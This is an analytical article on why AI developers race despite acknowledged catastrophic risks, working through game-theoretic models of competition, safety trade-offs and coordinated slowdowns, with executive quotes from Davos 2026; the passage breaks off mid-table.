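# Why AI Developers Race Despite Known Risks: Commercial Competition, Engagement, Military Demand and Intention

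## What an AI race is, and what counts as a structural cause

"AI race" usually means the competition among companies and among states to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Companies whose models are among the most capable are called frontier developers, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as good as a skilled person at nearly every intellectual task. Many in the field expect superintelligence, far beyond any human ability, to follow. The leaders of these companies have said publicly that such systems could do catastrophic harm. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have tried to explain why people who believe this keep building AI, and why they do it so fast.

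At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate pausing work on bigger models to let regulation and society catch up, if every other large AI company was willing to do the same. "I think so," Hassabis replied, in an exchange that the blog post *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces. He added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

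Hassabis shared the other conversation with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who discussed the pace of development rather than a pause. Amodei thought AI better than humans at everything might be only one or two years away, and wished it would take the five to ten years Hassabis expected. The moderator pointed out that he could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce.

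Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic slowed down. In that same conversation, Hassabis said DeepMind was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly", and Amodei explained how models that write code would speed up the development of their successors. In June, Anthropic, by then valued at $965 billion, filed confidentially to go public. According to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), days later Anthropic suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from a slowdown, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement.

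### How far the risks are known

The risks are known in the sense that the people who run these companies acknowledge them, but nobody knows how large they are. Amodei's list at Davos included losing control of autonomous systems smarter than any human, bioterrorism by individuals, misuse by states, mass loss of jobs, and risks nobody has thought of yet. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some of their staff go further. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026, warning that the leading labs are "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called it risky to race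 towards models that build improved versions of themselves, and told Fortune (2026) that he favoured both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

Estimates of the danger are opinions, since nobody has observed the systems they describe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, of whom between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of disaster on the largest scale. The median forecast for extinction alone is nearer 5%. The paper uses 15% as a working figure for catastrophe and warns that the studies behind it are highly uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which over 100 experts contributed, also cautions that experts differ widely on how likely a loss of control is, according to a summary by Inside Privacy. A developer who puts the danger at 1% faces a different decision from one who puts it at 20%,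 even if they have the same rivals.

### Competition, prize race and arms race

Using the word "race" for several kinds of rivalry causes much confusion. In ordinary competition, firms try to win customers with a better or cheaper product. There is no finish line, and a firm that falls behind this year can catch up the next. In a race for a prize, most of the gain goes to whoever arrives first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that a race needs a clearly defined goal ("there is no GDP race"). For AI, they take the goal to be a lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else.

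Whether AI development is a prize race therefore depends partly on whether AI systems will soon do AI research without human help. If they do, a small lead could compound into a huge one; otherwise, followers can copy and catch up. When the moderator at Davos asked both men which they expected, Hassabis was sure that AI would not be "a normal technology", but called it an open question whether the loop of self-improvement would close completely. A firm can act because it expects a prize, even if the prize turns out not to exist.

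Fear drives an arms race between states more than revenue does. The political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the underlying problem as the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps notes that AI worsens this dilemma because progress is in code and data, which cannot be counted the way missiles can. Whether the United States and China are in such a race is disputed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find that the story of a race has taken hold in Washington while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

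One company can be in all of these races at once if it sells subscriptions, hopes to be first to self-improving systems, and cites China as its reason for haste. All of them involve capability racing, which means developing more capable AI faster than one would choose to without rivals. Only the extra speed that rivals cause counts as racing. Hassabis told the Davos audience that he had spent his whole career on AI because he saw it as the ultimate tool for science, and a person with that ambition might hurry even without rivals. No one can tell from a release schedule how much of a developer's speed is due to rivals.

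### Structure, intention and belief

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is the standard source in this field for the idea that a situation can produce danger without anyone wanting it. It observed that analysts mostly sorted AI risks into accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend, and misuse, where a person uses it to do harm. Both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, where removing the malicious user or giving the engineer more patience and skill would make the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a structural perspective for cases where the level of risk would stay about the same even if one person or firm behaved differently. They compared these cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than which event set the snow moving.

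They borrow one illustration from the First World War. On a prominent reading, Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped to turn largely defensive moves into a general war. The railways worked as designed and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue over how much they mattered.)

Their other case is a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that braking off because an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. The pressure from the market and from inside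 the company was real, but people still chose to switch off the braking. Calling the cause "structural" asserts that other engineers in the same position would have done the same, which one case can't show.

A structural driver is a feature of the situation, such as the number of rivals or the size of the prize, that pushes anyone in it in the same direction. Intention is what a developer aims at and values, such as profit, glory, scientific discovery or the safety of strangers. Belief is what the developer takes to be true, for instance about the chance of disaster or the distance to the nearest rival. We treat belief separately from intention because people who want the same thing can act differently if their forecasts differ. For example, Amodei and Hassabis both said they wanted more time, and one of them thought he had a year or two.

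### Two games that look alike

Game theory makes the idea of a structural push precise with the concept of an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing only its own. Roussel and colleagues illustrate this with two friends who have different favourite coffee shops but would each rather sit together than alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. A situation can have more than one equilibrium, and an equilibrium need not be anyone's first choice.

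Suppose now that developers A and B can each hold back or speed up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, with these payoffs (A's comes first in each cell):

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A speeds up** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by speeding up and 3 by holding back. If B speeds up, A gets 2 by speeding up and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by speeding up whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is that both speed up (bottom right cell), although both would prefer the outcome where both hold back (top left).

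Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states to superintelligence has a different shape, because war or loss of control would ruin the winner as well. They call it a trust dilemma; the more common name is an assurance game:

| | B holds back | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A speeds up** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A does best to copy B. If B holds back, A earns 10 by holding back and 2 by speeding up. If B speeds up, A earns 1 by speeding up and 0 by holding back. There are two equilibria, and the players can get stuck in the bad one simply because each expects the other to speed up.

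Because of this difference, enough trust can lead A to hold back in the assurance game. Let *p* be A's confidence that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to A on average, and speeding up is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* exceeds one ninth, so with these numbers A needs to be only about 11% confident. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, the threshold would rise to one half. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could sustain a treaty even if they were far from perfect, because an inspector only has to reassure people who already want to comply.

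In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives an expected payoff of 3*p* for holding back and 2 + 2*p* for speeding up. Speeding up is worth more for every value of *p* from 0 to 1, so A does better by speeding up even if it is certain that B will hold back. Trust alone therefore cannot end the race, at least when the parties play only once and cannot retaliate later, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of 1.5 on anyone who speeds up would cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 from mutual restraint, and turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. A penalty above 2 would make holding back the better choice whatever the rival did.

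It is unclear which game the two executives described. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* called it a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone, but that reason fits both tables. Hassabis's "I think so" does not settle the matter either. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would also advocate a pause for everyone, since 3 is better than 2, and would then gain by breaking it. The writer Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI*, called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say" when no one expects all the others to agree.

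Amodei's remarks suggest that he sees competition with Hassabis and competition with China as different games. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". That confidence fits an assurance game. When he discussed China, he talked about enforcement, which matters most when one expects the other side to cheat.

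A third possibility is *deadlock*, a game in which both sides prefer racing together to holding back together, so the race poses no dilemma for them. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, gives each round this form, with 2 points each if both players work unsafely and 1 each if both work safely. Over the whole race, however, unsafe work carries a chance *p* of losing everything. Two safe players can expect 59 points each, and two unsafe players 68 × (1 − *p*), so both do better working unsafely only if the risk is below about 13%. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related result in a formal model of two firms. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, a firm continues whatever its rival does, but when the risk is high, it would stop if and only if its rival stopped.

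### The forces at issue, and the problem of separating them

Commercial competition is the most familiar explanation for the haste, because a company that delays may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. A second explanation is engagement, which is how companies measure whether people use their products often, at length and with approval. Companies gain from engagement, so they may design systems that please users more than they serve them. A third is military demand, from armed forces that want to buy AI and from governments that fear a rival's lead. These pressures may not all make AI more capable sooner. Some may mainly change what developers use their capabilities for.

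Structural causes may not work independently of what developers want and believe. Each number in the tables is a developer's own valuation. The 10 for mutual restraint depends on the number of rivals and the size of the prize, which are structural, but also on how likely the developer thinks disaster is and how much it minds harm to other people. A change in any of these factors may turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma or deadlock. An outsider who sees only that a company sped up cannot tell which factor was responsible.

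To identify the cause of a race, we need to ask whether other people in the same position would have raced just as hard, and whether these people would have raced in a different position. Even if the situation would have pushed anyone to race, the people involved may still be responsible for what they did, and perhaps for helping to create the situation.

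## Why a developer that fears disaster may still speed up

The tables in the previous section took their payoffs as given. A formal model can instead start from how a team wins the race and what can go wrong, then work out how much danger a developer would accept. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work refers to. It examines how careful rival teams would be if each believed that the first powerful AI might end in disaster.

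### Trading safety for a better chance of winning

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

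A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks it is for a rival to succeed first. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, μ, sets how much capability counts. Skimping on safety can decide the race when μ is small, but it gains little when μ is large because the teams' capabilities usually differ too much.

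Suppose two teams, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, both take every precaution. Each wins half the time and nothing goes wrong, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team gives up one percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises to about 51% and its AI still works 99% of the time, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.505. The other team has the same incentive, and each keeps cutting safety in response to the other until both reach *s* = 0.5. Each team still wins half the time, but half of all races now end in disaster, so a series of cuts that each looked beneficial to the team making it has lowered both teams' expected payoff to 0.25.

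To see why it stops there, suppose a team that knows nothing about anyone's capability cuts safety by a further tiny amount, ε. Capabilities are spread evenly over a range of length μ, so the cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team, since its AI works with probability *s*. Losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Winning is therefore worth *se* more than losing, and the higher chance of winning is worth ε*se*/μ to the team.

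The cut also makes the team's AI more likely to fail, by ε. But this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = μ/(*en*)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, the formula gives 1 or more and the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). It rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as capability counts for more.

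Every team in this model knows the odds exactly, and none ranks any outcome below disaster. The danger depends on the teams' attitudes as well as the structure of the race. If enmity, *e*, is zero, the teams take every precaution no matter how many of them there are. In the formula, *e* and the number of teams, *n*, appear only as a product, so doubling the enmity does exactly as much harm as doubling the number of teams. Armstrong and colleagues treat enmity as something people can reduce by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims.

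However, *e* depends on the size of the prize and the developer's forecasts as well as its values, so it doesn't measure intention alone. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival beat it has a high *e* without any ill will. A government that expects a rival to use AI to dominate it has a high *e* because of that belief, which may be wrong.

### Why knowing more can make the race more dangerous

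The most surprising result concerns information. Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and vary only what they know:

| What each team knows | Safety of the winning team | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 1 | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | Its lead over the other team, up to 1 | 42% |

In the first row μ equals *en*, so the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that teams don't know their own capability was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

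A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting precautions, because it will rarely win, and its own carelessness adds to its risk only if it does. Weak teams therefore cut the most. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety of 0.25, while one with the maximum capability of 2 takes every precaution. Because stronger teams are more careful, the scores are closer together, and a small cut in precautions makes any team more likely to overtake a rival than it would if the scores were further apart. The stronger team still wins every time. Its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3, which leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster.

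When both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is 0.3 ahead, it has to limit its safety to 0.3 to avoid being overtaken. If it chose 0.4, the other team could win by dropping its own safety just below 0.1, and it would, because with *e* = 1 losing is worth nothing to it. Two teams with random capabilities are less than 1 apart in three races out of four, so the leader usually has to choose less than full safety.

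The ranking of the last two rows depends on the numbers. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows anything, 78% if each team knows its own capability and 67% if everything is public. The ranking also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so that even the smallest lead decides the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, so that a higher score only improves the odds of winning. States that learn they are far apart then take more care, while states that learn they are close cut their precautions. The first effect is stronger unless small leads are very likely to decide the race, so public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in most of their cases.

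At least one historical case supports Emery-Xu and colleagues, who quote Albert Einstein's 1947 remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. They also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more to the outcome, because safety is then a public good that each side leaves partly to the other.

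### Racing towards a goal with negative expected value

In the 2013 model, every team must race and the lowest payoff is zero, so no team expects to lose by racing. A real developer can stay out, and if it thinks catastrophe likely enough, it should expect reaching the goal to leave it worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that such a developer may race anyway.

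In the model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to end in catastrophe but delays its arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, their expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, but they keep racing.

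Wioletta Dziuda explained this choice to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. She said that because other firms are racing, and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 70 to whichever firm deploys it first, that deploying it costs 6, and that there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. The firm that deploys first can expect 0.6 × 70 − 0.4 × 100 − 6 = −4, so without rivals it would do better not to deploy. But if a rival is about to deploy the same system at the same risk, a firm that holds back gains nothing if the AI works and still loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, for an expected −40. It therefore does better to deploy first, even though it expects to lose 4.

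Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, but past the critical number it makes AGI less safe. Bueno de Mesquita also concludes that firms in such a race may support regulation because common rules would relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety, so an executive's call for regulation need not be motivated by public spirit.

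Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts a similar argument into algebra, for two rivals deciding whether to deploy AGI. Let π be the chance that the AI works safely, *V* its value to the winner, *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each side and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are:

- Deploying first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
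- Waiting while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first cancels it and leaves π*V* − *I*. Deploying therefore beats waiting whenever *V* is greater than *I*/π, which is 10 with the numbers above. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only if *V* is greater than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, or about 77. Tan calls the range between these limits the "suicide region", and a prize of 70 falls inside it. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the upper limit would rise to about 677, but the lower limit would stay at 10, so deployment would be no less likely.

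Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a side that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. In the AGI case, a developer that waits cannot expect the same safety.

### Whether one's own speed changes the risk

Tan's result depends on some strong premises, including that a developer's rival will deploy even if the developer waits. Suppose instead that if the developer waits, the rival deploys with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody does. In the example, the developer's average loss is then 40*q* if it waits and 4 if it deploys, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 10%. A developer that is fairly sure its rival will wait should also wait, as in the assurance game.

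Tan acknowledges this objection and discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the model describes players who have yet to start, whereas in a race already under way each side has to take the other's acceleration as given. This seems right for the last moments before deployment, but less convincing for the earlier years of research. During those years developers can watch and respond to each other, and Fudenberg and Koh found that firms facing a high risk would rather stop if their rivals stopped.

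The most important premise is that the danger is the same no matter who deploys or when. If a rival who no longer felt rushed spent longer on safety, waiting would lower the chance of catastrophe a little. Waiting would then reduce the expected loss by that drop in probability multiplied by *D*, while deploying first would still gain π*V* − *I*, which is 36 in the example. With *D* at 100, waiting is better only if it lowers the risk by more than 36 percentage points. The threshold falls to 3.6 points with *D* at 1,000 and 0.36 points with *D* at 10,000.

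So the catastrophe cancels out of a developer's decision only if the developer's own haste adds nothing to the risk. If it adds any risk, a bad enough catastrophe will deter the developer, and the worse the catastrophe, the less added risk it takes. A developer who values humanity's survival at more than a hundred times the prize would speed up only if sure that doing so raised the risk by no more than a fraction of a percentage point.

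A developer's values also matter again here, because *D* depends on how much it minds the deaths of other people. If the premise held exactly, *D* would drop out for a selfish developer and a saintly one, and they would behave alike, but they behave differently once speed adds to the risk.

There are good reasons to think that racing adds to the risk. In Tan's own model, AI is safer the longer developers spend on safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing also makes that research less useful. Much of it consists of evaluating how dangerous a system is, and an evaluation helps only if the developer is prepared to hold back when the result is bad. A racing developer therefore gets less safety at every level of capability. To reflect this, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for mutual racing in their prisoner's dilemma from 2 to 1. This makes mutual racing worse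 for developers but doesn't by itself end it, because a developer that abstains alone still gets 0.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models developers who each decide how tightly to restrict their technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but a catastrophe follows if any developer passes an unknown threshold. Only the least restrained developer affects the risk, so a developer behind it can catch up and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. Any further loosening by the developer in front raises the risk. In this model, the argument that "they would do it anyway" can therefore justify catching up with a rival but not pulling ahead.

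In Polborn's model, all players end up equally unrestrained, at a level that depends only on the player who most wants to win. The paper's example of the opposite temperament is Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. When colleagues warned in 1942 that an atomic explosion might set off the oceans or the atmosphere, Compton first thought that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of ending mankind. He later let the work go on, after calculations put the chance at slightly under three in a million, a precision Polborn calls "pure fantasy". In the model, a cautious player like Compton makes everyone safer by holding back only if no rival is willing to go further.

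Polborn also finds that two rivals can be the most dangerous number, at least when the players value victory much less than survival. In a larger field, a small step forward is less likely to decide who wins, so rivals have less reason to take one. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, including Polborn, report the opposite, so even in theory, more competitors do not always mean more danger. The two models attribute the danger to different choices. In one, firms move resources out of safety; in the other, they leave off restrictions whose only drawback is a loss of power.

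A developer may also believe that AGI would be safest in its own hands. Tan calls the resulting incentive the "saviour premium", which equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the developer's own chance of safe deployment and its rival's. If the firm in the example thinks it has a 60% chance of deploying safely and its rival has only 50%, going first is worth another 10. That is more than the 6 it costs to deploy, so the firm would go ahead even if AGI had no commercial value. Fear of catastrophe then speeds up the race, and the developer who worries most has the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer developer, although at most one of them can be right.

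Tan also assumes an unusually lopsided prize, in which the loser gets almost nothing because AGI would let its owner dominate every field, from research to war. If the loser kept a quarter of the value, the smallest prize worth deploying for would double from 10 to 20. With an equal split, going first would never be better than waiting. Companies that sell competing models do not yet face such a lopsided split, though they may act as if they soon will.

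### How much of the haste rivals cause

None of these arguments quantifies the extra speed. Gan (2026) tries to estimate it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* for the "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A company that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months with dangerous systems in use.

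In the model, when the companies race, they put half their computing power into capability research and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that serves their joint interest, the share drops to 0.06%, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. Such a small share is enough because computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%.

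To explain the gap, Gan asks how much a month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a company accepted it. The hazard here is the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough, which only makes up for receiving the payoff a month later. A racing company demands 8.3%, for two further reasons:

- The hazard externality adds 0.5%. Each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two. It therefore wants three times the reduction, or 0.75% in all.
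- The contest adds 7.5%. A company that waits a month while its rivals don't gives them better odds of winning the commercial prize, which makes up half the total value at stake. In the model, a lead of one year multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5.

It is tempting to conclude that the contest causes nearly all of the danger. But the two forces multiply each other, as Gan's figures for the chance of catastrophe show:

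| | Arriving earlier helps to win the prize | Arrival time does not affect the prize |
|---|---|---|
| **Each company counts a third of the danger it adds** | 75% | 12% |
| **Each company counts all of the danger it adds** | 33% | 6% |

The full gap, from top left to bottom right, is 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first (moving right along the top row) lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing the externality first (moving down the left column) lowers it by 42 points, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because a company that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private reason for speed, including the prize. Neither order is the correct one, so Gan averages the two results and attributes 65% of the gap to the contest.

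The contest's share of the gap also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the gap when removed first and 20% when removed second. The average is 44%, so the externality becomes the larger part.

In Gan's model, unlike Tan's, each company's speed always adds to the total risk, so even one company that slowed down alone would lower it somewhat. If every company published all its capability findings at once, the companies would slow to the pace of the common rule. Each company's research would move all of them forward together, so nobody could get ahead and each would bear all the danger it added. Full sharing would therefore end the race, even though the 2013 result on information suggests that knowing how close a rival is may intensify one. Gan concedes that real publication falls short of full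 sharing, because releases come late, companies keep some research private, and findings also reach foreign rivals.

The calibration has serious limits, and Gan is open about most of them. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan calls them illustrative. Gan also assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest so that this is their best choice. The contest's contribution is what remains after subtracting the other two reasons for speed, so its large share follows mostly from the speed Gan assumed.

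The exercise shows only that if companies race that fast at that level of risk, impatience and the hazard externality are not enough to explain it. Gan labels the remainder "contest", but ambition, a love of discovery or a more optimistic forecast of the risk would produce the same remainder. At a 75% risk, companies racing at the assumed speed demand 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the common rule does, compared with about 7 times as much at a 25% risk. An observer who overestimates how dangerous the developers think AI is will therefore also overestimate how hard their rivals are pushing them.

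The calibration fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12% or the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months. In either case, the assumed racing speed is not an equilibrium, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, but those forecasts also cover slower paths, so a forecast for a full-speed takeoff should be higher.

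Gan's hazard externality is also narrower than its name suggests, because it includes the danger that one company imposes on the other two but not the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. The 69 months is the pace that would suit the three companies' combined interests. Including the public's losses could change that pace, and would make the externality a larger part of the explanation.

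## When rivals can slow down together, and what one firm's restraint achieves

In most of the models in the previous section, each developer chooses its speed or precautions only once, but real companies watch each other for years and can change course. In two 2026 papers, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask whether this lets rivals avoid disaster without a government forcing them to. The first paper models firms that can never restart development once they stop, while the second allows them to pause and resume.

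### When stopping is final

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until each decides to stop. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently wipe out both firms' profits. The likelihood of disaster depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger ends and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

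A firm deciding whether to continue compares how fast further development would raise its profit, as a proportion of its current profit, with how likely a disaster is in the meantime. If the firm assumes that its rival's technology will stay at its current level, it overestimates the profit from continuing, because a real rival would be advancing too. The point where even this firm would stop is the upper limit on how far development can go in equilibrium, as long as each firm immediately sees what the other does. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, once it is the only one still developing, will want to stop as well. The lower limit is the point where a monopolist would stop.

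In one of the paper's examples, each unit of development raises a firm's profit at a rate of 30% by improving its product, and firms that are level gain another 50% by taking customers from each other. The risk of disaster starts at 20% per unit of time and grows at a rate of 40% per unit of development. The ceiling is then about 3.5 units of development, by which point the risk has reached 80%, and the floor is about 1.9. Both limits would be about 1.0 if technology had no effect on market share, so rivalry makes the firms in this example go much further before they stop.

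### Slow news and distrust

Firms may go past the ceiling if it takes them time to learn that a rival has stopped. During that time, the firm that stopped loses business, and the danger continues because its rival is still developing. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

How slowly news must travel to sustain a race depends on the payoffs. In the paper's main example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average, and the firms would stop immediately if they could see each other. Payoffs are multiples of a firm's current profit per unit of time. Each firm gets 10 if both stop and 1.18 if both race until disaster. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74. Stopping first risks a small loss for a large gain, so racing forever is an equilibrium only if news that a firm has stopped takes, on average,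 more than 15 units of time to reach its rival.

When the firms learn of each other's actions sooner, they do stop, but each prefers to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. While they wait, they push the technology past the ceiling. The shorter the delay in learning what the other firm has done, the less they overshoot, roughly in proportion.

Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy", though a developer who thought the risk was close to zero would behave in the same way. If news takes two units of time on average, the formulas give these results for the example:

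- If each firm is less than about 9% confident that its rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, there is one equilibrium in which rational firms stop at once and another in which they never stop.
- Above about 17%, a firm gains by stopping first if it expects its rival to race until it hears the news. At 50% confidence, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4%.

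The thresholds are this low only because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the race. Faster news of a stop encourages a firm to stop first, since a rational rival will follow sooner. But it also means a firm loses less by breaking an agreement to stop on a set date and racing on until the other firm's stop is confirmed. At about 8% confidence, the firms can stop together if news takes more than 2.3 units of time. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and below 0.56 a firm does better by stopping first. A partial improvement in monitoring can therefore rule out an agreement that worse monitoring would have allowed.

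### When firms can pause and resume

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) drop the assumption that stopping is final. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, such as the state of research on keeping AI under control, rises at a fixed speed *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the leader is above the threshold, and the risk then either stays constant or grows as the leader moves further above it. Pacing means staying level with the threshold.

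Let α be the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's capability lowers it. A firm that races gains 1 − *g* more capability per unit of time than one that paces. If its rival's course stays the same, this makes its profit grow faster by (1 − *g*)α. If both firms race, each gains only (1 − *g*)(α − β). These two numbers divide the possibilities into three regions, depending on λ, the effective risk per unit of time in a race that starts from the threshold:

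- **Only racing**, if λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). Both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, even after counting the danger to their profits.
- **Racing or pacing**, if λ is between the two numbers. Both are equilibria.
- **Only pacing**, if λ is above (1 − *g*)α. Racing is so dangerous that a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

The first region is a deadlock. To see what happens in the middle region, take the paper's values of α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, which put the limits at 0.5 and 1, and let λ be 0.9. Suppose first that two level firms must choose once and for all whether to pace or race. With a constant risk above the threshold and the paper's discount rate of 3, the model's payoff formula gives:

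| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.26, 0.42 |
| **A races** | 0.42, 0.26 | 0.34, 0.34 |

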